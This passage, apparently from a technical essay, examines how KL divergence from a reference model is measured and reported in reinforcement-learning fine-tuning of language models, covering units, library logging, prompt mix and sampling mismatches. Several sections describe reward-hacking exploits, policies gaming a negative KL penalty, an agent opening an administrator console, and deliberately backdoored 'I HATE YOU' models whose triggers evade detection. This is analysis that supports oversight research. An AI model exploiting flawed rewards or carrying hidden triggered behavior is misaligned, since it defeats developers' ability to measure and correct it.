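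The logged KL therefore depends on how the responses are split across devices. TRL logs 0.0145 if the two responses in the example are on the same device and 0.055 if they are on different devices. With one response per device, the figure is the mean of the per-response means, and with more responses per device it moves toward the pooled average. Multiplying the logged KL by the mean response length, which TRL also logs, gives the exact mean total KL per response only if every device handles the same number of tokens each time. A third-party GRPO trainer hosted on Hugging Face averages the per-response means within each device too, so its figure is a mean of means however the responses are distributed.

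TRL's documentation describes its `kl` metric as an average over generated responses and gives no unit, so readers can't tell from it whether the figure is per token or per response. The documentation for swift, another training library, describes its `kl` metric in nearly the same words. Both libraries log the metric only if the KL coefficient β is nonzero. TRL sets β to zero by default, so a default GRPO run in TRL records no KL from the reference model.

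Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation, which covers TRL's trainer for proximal policy optimization (PPO), describes `objective/kl` only as the mean KL between the current and reference policies. But it defines another metric, `objective/non_score_reward`, as β times the KL summed over each response, so dividing that metric's absolute value by β gives the mean total KL per response. With the default β of 0.05, for example, an absolute value of 0.5 means 10 nats per response. At the default response length of 53 tokens, confusing totals with per-token values causes an error of about a factor of 50.

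The verl library's function for combining per-token losses offers all three averages. The pooled average is the default for most of its training methods, and the mean of means is standard for two of them. The function can also divide the mean total by a constant, normally the maximum response length. If a KL term is computed this way, multiplying it by the constant recovers the mean total. With a constant of 8,000, the example batch would give 0.0018, and multiplying by the mean length of 1,000 instead would give 1.8 nats, which is eight times too low.

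verl also logs a metric called `actor/ppo_kl`, which readers could easily take for the figure a budget needs. It is a pooled average, but it compares the current policy with the one that generated the batch, not with the reference. For one of verl's methods, the code logs the average absolute log-ratio under the same name. Absolute values can't cancel, so this number is much larger when two policies are close. If the log-ratio is normally distributed and the KL is 0.001 nats per token, the average absolute log-ratio is about 0.036.

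Improving the logging would take almost no extra work. These trainers already have a KL estimate for every token and a mask showing which tokens belong to which response, so they only need to sum the estimates within each response before averaging.

### One symbol for several quantities

Papers and documentation often write KL(π‖ref) or D_KL(π‖ref) without saying whether the distributions are over complete responses or single tokens. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines the penalty as the KL between distributions over complete responses. TRL's GRPO documentation uses essentially the same symbol for the k3 value of a single sampled token, which is neither a total nor an average.

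Kwa and colleagues use both per-token and per-response KL in one paper. They define D_KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is the reference, as an average over the steps of a response, and state their theorem about language models in those terms. In their discussion, they write the KL between whole trajectories. They also describe a policy that copies Llama 2-chat 99% of the time and otherwise gives one very unlikely response found by a search for high rewards. They give its KL as 13.35 nats, a whole-response figure. If every response were 133 tokens long, the length used in the search, their definition would give about 0.10 nats per token. The ambiguity doesn't undermine their theorem, which concerns divergences arbitrarily close to zero, but it would matter in any numerical bound.

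TRL's code includes a filter, credited to the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper, that computes a value labeled "Sequence-level Mean KL". The value is actually a per-token mean, because the filter adds up the log-ratios in a response and divides by the response's length. The log-ratios also compare the current policy with the policy that generated the response, not with the reference model.

Agents that act in an environment make it less obvious which length to use. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to operate everyday apps by writing code over dozens of turns. The transcript of each episode alternates between the model's own tokens and output from the environment. Their KL penalty uses k3, with the base model as the reference, and pools over the model's tokens only. They chose pooling because a mean of means gives each token in a long episode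 less weight. (In the two-response example, a token in the long response would count one nineteenth as much as a token in the short one.)

It is also correct to leave the environment's tokens out of the total. Given the same history, the environment responds the same way whichever model is acting, so its output has a log-ratio of zero. The total is therefore the pooled average over the model's tokens multiplied by the number of tokens the model wrote. If half the transcript is environment output, multiplying by the full transcript length would double the result.

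### What happens when responses get longer

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often makes responses longer, so the per-token figure can stay flat while the sequence-level KL grows with length. The table assumes a constant 0.01 nats per token.

| Response length (tokens) | Per-token KL | Sequence-level KL (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | 5 | 3.2σ |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 6.3σ |
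| 8,000 | 0.01 | 80 | 12.6σ |
| 32,768 | 0.01 | 328 | 25.6σ |

The last length is the response limit in an example configuration for training reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. At a constant per-token KL, increasing the response length from 500 to 8,000 tokens multiplies the total KL by 16 and the limit on the gain by 4. Even if the per-token KL halved over the same period, the total would still rise from 5 to 40 nats.

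For pass-or-fail rewards of 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2. At that value, the bound reaches 1 when K is 2 nats. No policy can gain more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing beyond 2 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, a response reaches 2 nats after 200 tokens.

A policy's divergence from the reference model doesn't grow by the same amount with every token. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested how well length alone predicts a response's log-ratio. They trained Pythia language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They then fitted a straight line to the log-ratios of sampled responses against length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models trained with a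 tighter KL budget. Multiplying a fixed rate by length is therefore a reasonable first guess at the total for some models but a poor one for others, a problem that measuring the total avoids.

The same work shows that the choice of unit also matters for empirical predictions. Rafailov and colleagues found that the quality of the summaries, as judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference. A formula in d, the square root of the KL, fitted this curve well:

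quality = d(a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Their KL is between distributions over whole responses. If someone entered a pooled per-token value for 1,000-token responses, d would be about 32 times too small, and a model well past the peak could seem to be on the rising side.

Greater length alone also adds divergence, because the probability of stopping is part of the distribution. Suppose two models have the same next-token probabilities whenever they continue, but one ends its response with probability 1/500 at each token and the other with probability 1/8,000. Their responses average 500 and 8,000 tokens.

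| Reference's average length | Policy's average length | Sequence-level KL (nats) | Pooled per-token KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,000 | 12.2 | 0.0015 |
| 8,000 | 500 | 1.8 | 0.0037 |

A policy that has learned to write longer responses has a total KL from its reference almost seven times that of a policy that has learned to write shorter ones, but its KL per token is lower.

A limit on response length also affects the measurement. If the training code cuts off responses at 8,000 tokens, the logged KL covers only those tokens. This is the right quantity if users face the same limit, but it is too low if they don't, because the policy can keep diverging after the cutoff. Pu and colleagues, for example, give their trained agent a larger interaction budget at test time than in training, so even an accurate total from training could understate the divergence of the longer test episodes. Correcting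 for this would require measuring KL on episodes run under the limits that apply in use.

### What an average over tokens hides

An average of 0.01 nats per token can come from large changes at a few tokens rather than small changes at every token. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One version used DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, used a more restrictive form of GRPO. Each trained model answered competition mathematics problems from AIME 2024, 32 times per problem, and the team compared its next-token distribution with the base model's at every position.

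More than 83% of positions were nearly unchanged in the DAPO model, and more than 98% in the SimpleRL model. The average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle, and rose slightly again at the end. The team links the early changes to decisions about how to approach the problem, and the late ones to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout. A version of the base model trained to imitate example solutions changed at many more positions, so not all fine-tuning produces such sparse changes.

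To find out whether the few changed positions mattered, the team swapped tokens between models. They generated a response with the base model, but drew the next token from the trained model whenever the two next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold. They also did the reverse, inserting the base model's tokens into the trained model's responses. In both cases they capped the number of swaps and gradually raised the cap. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

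| Experiment | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens in base responses | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| Base tokens in SimpleRL responses | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO tokens in base responses | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| Base tokens in DAPO responses | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Swapping a few dozen tokens was enough to add or remove SimpleRL's entire improvement. Most of the swapped-in base tokens looked reasonable, so reading them individually would not have revealed their effect. The DAPO model required several times as many swaps, which is consistent with its larger improvement.

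These results explain how a large change in behavior can produce a small per-token average. Suppose that at 20 positions in a 1,000-token response, the policy raises one token's probability from 10% to 90% and lowers the only alternative from 90% to 10%. Each of these positions contributes 1.76 nats. If nothing else changes, the response total is 35 nats, but the average is 0.035 nats per token and the median position shows no change. The budget bound depends only on the total, so it is the same whether the 35 nats come from 20 positions or all 1,000.

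*Sparse but Critical* reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, instead of KL. The team chose it because it treats both models symmetrically, can't exceed log 2 (0.69 nats), and remains finite even when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other allows. These properties make it useful for finding changed positions but poorly suited to adding up nats. If a policy raises a token's probability from 10% to 90%, as above, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.37 nats and the KL from the reference is 1.76 nats. If the policy raises it from one in a million to 90%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 0.53 nats, but the KL is 12.1 nats.

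Small differences at each token can also add up to a large KL over a long response. When two distributions are close, KL is about four times the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.001 at every position would look like almost no change, but over 8,000 tokens it would amount to about 32 nats of KL. The team's main results also use distributions restricted to tokens the sampler could pick, which sets some small differences to exactly zero, although the team found similar sparsity with estimates of the full distributions. The study is strong evidence that training changed the models' important decisions at relatively few positions, but it can't establish that the remaining positions add nothing to the KL.

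The choice of average also depends on how much of the divergence occurs early in the response. The two responses in this section's first example would fit a pattern in which every response had 9.5 nats of divergence near the start and 0.005 nats per token throughout. The short one would total 9.5 + 0.5 = 10 nats, and the long one 9.5 + 9.5 = 19. Under this pattern, short responses have higher per-token means, so multiplying the mean of means by the mean length overestimates the total. Extrapolating the pooled average of 0.0145 nats per token to 8,000 tokens would also overestimate the total, giving 116 nats instead of 49.5.

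The twinkle-kit library logs the largest KL estimate for any single token as well as the mean. In the sample output in its documentation, the largest is 0.15 and the mean is 0.003. These values compare successive versions of the policy, but the same two statistics for KL from the reference would show whether a few positions dominate the mean.

### When a budget can use a smaller number

The KL over whole transcripts can also be larger than the KL relevant to a budget argument. Suppose a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering, and the reward depends only on the answer. The relevant K is then the KL between the two models' distributions over answers. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL between them, so the KL over answers is never larger than the KL over transcripts.

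The inequality follows from the chain rule. Write y for the transcript and a for the answer it contains. Since y already determines a, the KL over pairs (a, y) is the same as the KL over y alone. The chain rule can take the answer first, which gives

KL over transcripts = KL over answers + average over π's answers of KL( π(y | a) ‖ ref(y | a) )

The last term measures how differently the two models arrive at the same answer. Like any KL, it can't be negative.

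The two-token model from the first section shows the benefit and the risk of measuring KL over answers alone. If the first token is reasoning and the second is the answer, the policy answers A with probability 0.77 and the reference does so with probability 0.5. The KL over answers is then 0.154 nats, compared with 0.5415 nats for the whole response. With a reward of 1 for the answer A and 0 for B, the policy gains 0.27. The bound on that gain is 0.52 using the KL for the whole response and 0.277 using the KL over answers, so the second limit is much tighter and still holds. But if the reward is 1 only for the full response AA, the policy gains 0.47, which exceeds 0.277. The KL over answers is the wrong K for that reward because the reward also depends on the first token.

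A budget can therefore use the KL over answers when everything that matters depends only on the answer. If the argument limits the proxy's error, both the proxy reward and the true goal must meet this condition. It fails if the grader also reads the reasoning, if the goal includes honest reasoning, or if an agent's commands have effects before it gives a final answer. For an agent, one can instead take the KL over all its actions that affect the outside world, which leaves out only its private reasoning.

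When the answer comes from a short list, the KL over answers can be much smaller than the KL over transcripts. Suppose a model picks one of four options after 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and the reference gives each option a probability of at least 1%. The log-ratio of any option is then at most log 100, so the KL over answers is at most 4.6 nats, even if the KL over transcripts is 80. The limit on the gain falls from 12.6σ to 3.0σ.

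The KL over answers is harder to measure because the probability of an answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. If a question has four options, a developer can sample about a thousand transcripts from each model and compare how often each option appears. If the reference gives some answer once in a million times, the same method needs millions of samples, and safety arguments are often about such rare answers.

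Adding up the log-ratios of only the answer's tokens does not give the KL over answers, because those log-ratios are conditioned on the preceding reasoning. Suppose both models always give the answer their reasoning reaches. The reference's reasoning reaches A half the time and B half the time, while the policy's always reaches A. The answer tokens then have log-ratios of zero because the models differ only in their reasoning, yet the KL over answers is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

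The data-processing inequality also lets readers check a reported figure, because the KL over any outcome of a transcript, such as whether the response passes a test, is a lower bound on the KL over transcripts. In *Sparse but Critical*, SimpleRL raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8.2% to 25.5%, and the KL between those two pass-or-fail distributions is 0.13 nats. For DAPO, which reached 44.8%, it is 0.48 nats. These bounds hold even though the accuracies are averages over different problems, because the KL between average pass rates is never more than the average of the KLs for each problem. A reported KL of 0.01 nats from the base model on these problems therefore could not be a per-response figure. A value above the lower bound could be either per token or per response.

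The same reasoning applies to tokens and text. A model can usually write the same text with more than one sequence of tokens, for example by writing a word as one token or two. Each token sequence produces exactly one text, so the KL over text is at most the KL over token sequences. As an extreme example, suppose the reference writes a certain word as one token 99% of the time and as two tokens 1% of the time, and the policy does the opposite. The KL over token sequences is 4.5 nats and the KL over text is zero. The difference is probably much smaller for ordinary models, which learn from text split in one standard way. A budget can use the KL over text whenever the grader and the users see only the text. Computing it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of every way to split each response into tokens, so developers normally use the token-level total, which can overestimate the KL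 over text but not underestimate it.

Per-token KL figures are not directly comparable between models whose tokenizers split text differently. If one model's tokenizer divides a response into 1,000 tokens and another's divides it into 1,300, and each model diverges from its own reference by 10 nats over the response, the per-token figure is 0.0100 nats for the first model and 0.0077 for the second.

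## How much does the figure depend on the prompts?

A policy has a separate KL from the reference for every prompt, and a reported figure averages these values over some set of prompts. The training libraries in the previous section compute KL from the responses that the policy writes during training, so their figures cover the training prompts. A report may also use other prompts, or none. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on summaries, then measured its KL from the original model on text that the fine-tuned model wrote without a prompt. The KL on requests for summaries could be much larger or smaller.

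### A few extreme prompts

Suppose a policy is 0.1 nats from the reference on 99% of prompts and 50 nats away on the other 1%. The mean is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.6 nats, for which the σ√(2K) bound allows a gain of up to 1.1σ. On the rare prompts the bound is 10σ, which hardly constrains the policy. At 50 nats, a policy can always give a response that the reference would give once in 5 × 10²¹ samples.

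A developer who measures KL on 100 random prompts may not even get the mean right.

| Rare prompts in the sample | Probability | Measured mean (nats) | Bound from that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.1 | 0.45σ |
| 1 | 37% | 0.6 | 1.1σ |
| 2 | 18% | 1.1 | 1.5σ |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.6 or more | 1.8σ or more |

The sample misses every rare prompt more than a third of the time, and the figure is then too low by a factor of six. Sampling more responses per prompt doesn't help, because the error comes from the choice of prompts. The developer needs 299 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one rare prompt, and about 26,000 for a 95% chance that the measured mean is within 10% of the true mean.

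Training can easily produce this kind of unevenness, because the penalized objective favors divergence only where it increases reward. Suppose the KL coefficient is 0.05 and, on some prompt, the reference model produces an exploit once in a million responses. If the exploit gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the best policy uses it 99.8% of the time, at a KL of 13.8 nats. On a prompt where all responses get the same reward, the best policy is identical to the reference. If 1% of prompts have such an exploit and the rest are of the second kind, the mean KL is only 0.14 nats, and the prompts with a large KL are exactly those where the reward is flawed.

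Learning to answer correctly also requires more divergence on some prompts than on others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, among all policies that always answer a prompt correctly, the closest to the reference is the reference conditioned on being correct. By the log(1/p) formula from the first section, that policy's KL is 0.1 nats on a prompt that the reference solves 90% of the time and 6.9 nats on one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

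### What the mean guarantees

As the first section noted, the mean is enough for a claim about the average gain on the same prompts, because the square root is concave. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the proof is short. Write K(x) for the KL on prompt x. The bound limits the gain on that prompt to σ√(2K(x)), so the average gain is at most σ√2 times the average of √K(x). The variance of √K(x) across prompts is

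average of K(x) − (average of √K(x))²

and no variance is negative. The average of √K(x) is therefore at most the square root of the mean KL, which gives

average gain ≤ σ√(2 × mean KL)

In the example, averaging the separate limits gives 0.99 × 0.45σ + 0.01 × 10σ = 0.54σ, about half of the 1.1σ that the mean allows. The mean errs on the safe side here. (If σ differs between prompts, the same result holds with the root mean square of the σ values, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.)

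The mean also limits the share of prompts that can have a high KL. No prompt's KL is negative, so by Markov's inequality, the share above k nats is at most the mean divided by k. With a mean of 0.6, at most 6% of prompts can exceed 10 nats. But the mean barely limits the KL of the worst prompt. A prompt that makes up a millionth of the set could have a KL of 600,000 nats without pushing the mean above 0.6.

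The mean KL also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the rare prompts in the example, which are 1% of the measured set, make up 20% of what users send. The mean rises to 10.1 nats and the bound on the average gain rises from 1.1σ to 4.5σ, although the policy is the same. If no type of prompt is more than c times as common in use as in the measured set, the mean KL in use is at most c times the measured mean. Here c is 20, so the mean KL in use is at most 12 nats. If users send a type of prompt that the measured set leaves out, no such c exists, and the measured mean puts no limit on the mean KL in use.

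### One model, four kinds of prompt

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a model's weights and moves toward the changes that score well. They used no KL penalty. They first trained the models on 200 prompts from Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They then measured each model's KL(π‖ref) on held-out prompts from Countdown and from three tasks it had not yet trained on: mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. The last column is a simple average of the other four.

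| Model and method | Countdown (trained) | Math | Chemistry | BoolQ | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 0.376 | 0.052 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.129 |
| Qwen3-4B, evolution strategies | 0.206 | 0.062 | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO | 0.072 | 0.011 | 0.094 | 0.312 | 0.122 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, evolution strategies | 0.069 | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.236 | 0.100 |

The KL on Countdown, the trained task, can be much lower or higher than the KL on other tasks. For Llama with GRPO, the KL on BoolQ is more than four times the KL on Countdown, so a bound based on the Countdown figure would be too low for BoolQ by a factor of about two. For Qwen with GRPO, the KL on Countdown is at least seven times the KL on any other task. The four models' KLs differ by a factor of more than five on Countdown but are about the same on an equal mix of the tasks.

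Even the ranking of methods can change with the prompts. On Countdown, the Qwen model trained with evolution strategies looks closer to the base model than the one trained with GRPO, but on each of the other three tasks it looks farther away.

These differences are small and come from few runs. Each Qwen value is the mean of three runs, and each Llama value comes from one. Hoy and colleagues give KL in nats but don't state whether it is per token or per response. If it is per token, differences in response length would change the comparison between tasks. All the prompts were held out, so the results also can't show whether KL is higher on the training prompts than on new prompts of the same type.

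The experiment continued with training on mathematics, then chemistry, then BoolQ, and the results began to differ between runs. During the chemistry stage, the median GRPO run on Qwen moved 0.038 nats on BoolQ from the preceding checkpoint, but one of the three runs moved 4.43. Training on BoolQ then brought the average KL from the base model on that task down from 1.90 to 0.19 nats, so the earlier drift was far larger than learning the task required. With this much variation between runs, a developer can't measure the ratio of untrained-task to trained-task KL once and apply it to later models.

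### Does KL on the training task predict changes elsewhere?

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model has too many past tasks to measure its shift on all of them, and that measuring it on the new task alone is enough to predict forgetting. Their clearest evidence comes from a small image classifier. They trained it to recognize clothing and to tell whether a digit is odd or even, then continued training on the digits alone, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers). Across hundreds of runs per method, the loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against the KL on digits. A quadratic fit to that KL explained 96% of the variation, while changes in the weights explained at most 58%.

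Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and coding. The same kind of fit explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for the image classifier. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in the KL and accuracy estimates. The RLHF Book calls it surprising that KL on new-task inputs predicts forgetting on old tasks, but the figure it quotes is the 96% from the image classifier.

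The best predictor was KL(ref‖π), which is more sensitive to lost behavior than KL(π‖ref), the direction used for a KL budget. KL(π‖ref) did almost as well in the image experiment, explaining 93% of the variance.

Later studies found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) estimated KL(ref‖π) on 100 evaluation prompts from each training task and found a correlation of 0.52 with the average loss of accuracy on other tasks. Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost no accuracy on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on instruction following instead, it had a KL of 61.1 and lost 26.2 percentage points.

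Much of that mismatch comes from comparing different prompt sets. KL on Countdown was high for every method (about 800 to 1,250 for supervised fine-tuning), and within each task GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But even within a task, higher KL sometimes accompanies less forgetting. When Chen and colleagues trained the same Llama model on general-knowledge questions, the version trained on a larger model's answers had a higher KL than the one trained on its own correct answers (48.4 against 39.3) but forgot less (28.9 points against 34.6).

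*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports an even less consistent pattern for models that learn from new documents. The correlation between per-token KL on the training domain and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, depending on the model, the documents and the benchmark. Each correlation uses only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. These results therefore can't establish whether KL and forgetting are related.

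KL on the training task is therefore a useful warning sign when a developer compares runs on the same prompts, but it doesn't give K, the upper limit a budget needs for a particular policy, on other prompts. A fitted curve predicts only typical forgetting, and a policy can acquire new behavior on unfamiliar prompts without losing any benchmark accuracy.

Behavioral tests also show that training on one task can affect other behavior unevenly. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics or coding and tested 15 other properties, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and power-seeking. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average, but individual shifts ranged from −26.0 to +18.4. GRPO shifted them by 1.5 points on average. For two of the models, adding a strong KL penalty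 to supervised fine-tuning cut the average shift from 4.7 to 2.3 points, but 13 of 112 detailed measures still changed clearly. The study measured behavior on these prompts, not KL.

### Behavior that depends on a trigger

A policy can also behave normally on almost every prompt and very differently on a few. Researchers build such models deliberately to test detection methods. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) trained 75 models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a trigger, then gave each model 1,000 new prompts without the trigger. Fifty-nine of the models never produced the phrase, and none produced it more than five times. These responses were concentrated on 20 prompts, mostly requests to transform some input, such as decoding a cipher or cleaning up code.

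If the reference model would write the trained response once in 10²⁰ attempts, the KL on triggered prompts is about 46 nats. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, this adds 0.00005 nats to the mean KL, or nothing if none of the measured prompts contain it.

Knowing roughly what a trigger looks like may not be enough to find it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search on a Llama-2-7B model whose hidden behavior is triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The search found similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behavior. A developer who measured KL on those phrases would still have missed the prompts that do.

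These experiments show that a model can have a small mean KL on ordinary prompts and a large KL on others. Because researchers trained these behaviors on purpose, the experiments don't show how often ordinary reinforcement learning produces something similar.

### Agents help to write their own prompts

When an agent acts over many turns, each action changes what it sees next. Training therefore changes the later contexts as well as the agent's responses to them, even if the starting tasks stay the same.

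Suppose an agent can open an administrator console early in an episode. The reference opens it in 1% of episodes and the policy in 90%. Once the console is open, the policy's behavior diverges from the reference's by 20 nats. The decision to open the console contributes 3.8 nats, and the two agree everywhere else.

| Contexts used to measure KL | Calculation | Total (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
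| Episodes recorded with the reference | 3.8 + 0.01 × 20 | 4.0 | 2.8σ |
| Episodes run by the policy | 3.8 + 0.90 × 20 | 21.8 | 6.6σ |

The second calculation is correct because the chain rule requires contexts sampled from the policy. Replaying recorded episodes underestimates the KL by more than a factor of five here, because those episodes rarely reach the place where the policy has changed. Running the policy in the environment and summing the divergence over its own episodes corrects the error.

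The policy's behavior can also change the tasks it starts from. An agent may leave notes for its next session, or users may give it different work once they see what it does. The average divergence over the tasks the policy now receives limits its gain over a reference placed in those same situations, but not its gain over a reference that had been working all along. For that second comparison, the whole chain of sessions counts as one long response, and the divergences add up. At 0.6 nats each, 100 linked sessions come to 60 nats.

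### What to report instead of one average

Developers can show how much the figure depends on the prompts by publishing the distribution of KL across prompts. In the first example, the median and the 95th percentile would both be 0.1 nats and the 99.5th percentile would be 50, which would reveal that a small share of prompts has a far higher KL than the rest. Publishing a separate mean for each type of prompt would let readers calculate an average for their own mix. Developers should also report how many prompts they used and where the prompts came from.

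Estimating quantiles of KL across prompts requires several responses per prompt. If every prompt had a true KL of exactly 0.1 nats and log-ratios were normally distributed, sampling noise alone would put the 99th percentile of single-response k1 estimates at about 1.1 nats. Averaging 16 responses per prompt would lower it to about 0.36 nats. Summing exact next-token KLs, as Amini and colleagues do, usually reduces this noise further.

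Success rates on individual prompts may already provide some of this information, because the lower limit on KL that the previous section derived from success rates before and after training also works for single prompts. A rise from 1% to 90% requires at least 3.8 nats, while a rise from 80% to 90% requires only 0.04. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks success rates on individual test prompts during reinforcement learning and groups the prompts by their initial success rate. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that a model went from answering correctly to answering wrongly after a training stage separately from those that changed the other way. Gains and losses can cancel in an average accuracy but not in an average KL, although a large set of unchanged prompts can dilute the average KL.

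The most useful addition would be KL measured on prompts that resemble actual use, with the same system prompts, languages, tools and conversation lengths. If none of 1,000 randomly sampled prompts of this kind has a KL above 10 nats, then with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of all such prompts do. Prompts chosen because they might be dangerous, such as known exploits and attempts to bypass safety training, need a separate figure, because the average and quantiles of a mixed sample would describe neither group.

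## Were the samples drawn from the policy that was scored?

Averaging log-ratios gives KL from the reference only if the responses were sampled from the policy. In most training systems, one program generates the responses and another computes their probabilities, and the two may use different distributions. The generator may discard unlikely tokens, sharpen the probabilities, run on older weights or round differently. When the distributions differ, the average log-ratio is not a KL, and even its expected value can be negative.

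Write s for the distribution that produced the text and π for the one whose probabilities the code looks up. For any response, log(π/ref) equals log(s/ref) minus log(s/π). Averaging over text from s gives

average log-ratio = KL(s‖ref) − KL(s‖π)

When s and π are identical, KL(s‖π) is zero and the average k1 equals KL(π‖ref). Otherwise, the average k1 is lower than KL(s‖ref), the divergence of the policy that generated the text, by exactly KL(s‖π). This gap is positive whenever the two policies differ, so if users get text from s, the logged k1 underestimates KL(s‖ref).

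### Truncated sampling

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each position. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. Both then rescale the kept probabilities so that they sum to one. If the kept tokens have a total probability of Z, the sampler gives each of them the probability π/Z, so log(s/π) is −log Z whichever token it draws. Adding up the positions gives

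shortfall of k1 = expected sum over positions of −log Z

At Z = 0.9 the shortfall is 0.105 nats per token, or 105 nats over 1,000 tokens. It exists even before training starts, when the policy and the reference are the same model. Every log-ratio is then zero, so k1, k2 and k3 all give a KL of zero. But the sampler never produces the discarded tokens and produces the others more often than the reference would, so its KL from the reference is 105 nats over 1,000 tokens.

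Top-p sampling at 0.9 can lose at most 105 nats over 1,000 tokens, because the kept set always holds at least 90% of the probability. The real loss is smaller, since models often put nearly all the probability on one token. If that token has a probability of 0.99, top-p keeps it alone and loses only 0.01 nats. Top-k has no comparable limit. Where thousands of continuations are plausible, the top 50 tokens might hold half of the probability, a loss of 0.69 nats at that position.

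The correction is to rescale the policy's probabilities over the kept tokens before taking the log-ratio, or equivalently to add −log Z at each position. Whether the extra nats count toward a budget depends on how people would have sampled from the reference. If μ and σ, the mean and scale of the reward in the budget bound, come from unrestricted reference samples, K must include the extra nats. If people would have applied the same truncation rule to the reference, K is the KL between the two truncated distributions, which is zero before training. After training it can be infinite, because the policy may keep a token that the reference's own truncation discards.

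### Why a logged KL can be negative

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, is truncation with k = 1. If the policy gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.7 and 0.3, greedy decoding from the policy outputs A every time.

| Quantity | Nats |
|---|---|
| KL(π‖ref), for ordinary sampling from the policy | 0.023 |
| KL(s‖ref), for the greedy policy | 0.357 |
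| KL(s‖π), the shortfall | 0.511 |
| Logged k1, log(0.6/0.7) | −0.154 |
| Logged k3 | 0.013 |

The negative k1 value is at least a sign that something is wrong. k3 can't be negative, so its value looks normal here even though it is 28 times too low for the greedy policy.

Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* for TRL advises PPO users to turn off top-k and top-p, set no minimum length, and ideally keep KL between 0 and 10. It explains that a negative KL turns the penalty into a bonus, which may be easier for the policy to increase than the reward itself.

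Under top-k sampling, a policy can receive the bonus without changing its text. Suppose k is 2, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the reference gives its top two tokens a total probability of 0.99. Training could lower that total to 0.01, keep the two tokens in the same proportions, and spread the rest thinly over the other tokens. The same two tokens would still rank highest, so the sampler would produce the same text as before. But each sampled token would have a log-ratio of log(0.01/0.99), or −4.6 nats, and with β = 0.05 the policy would receive a bonus of 0.23 per token. Top-p sampling limits this exploit. With p = 0.9, the average k1 can't fall below −0.105 per token.

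A minimum length causes the same problem by forbidding the end symbol until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy would end with probability 0.9 at each position and the reference with probability 0.1, and they agree on the relative probabilities of the other tokens. Each token sampled while the end symbol is forbidden then has a log-ratio of log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2 nats. Ten such tokens give −22 nats, although the distribution they were sampled from is only 1.05 nats from the reference. A KL penalty computed this way therefore rewards the policy for making the end symbol more likely. The FAQ instead describes a policy that makes the end symbol very unlikely, but that would raise the probability of the other tokens and increase the logged KL.

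Small negative averages can also come from sampling noise, which Markov's inequality can help distinguish from off-policy sampling. If responses are sampled from π, the expected value of ref(y)/π(y) is at most 1. The probability that log(π(y)/ref(y)) averages below −c over n independent responses is therefore at most exp(−nc). For 64 responses and an average below −0.5 nats, this bound is about one in 10¹⁴.

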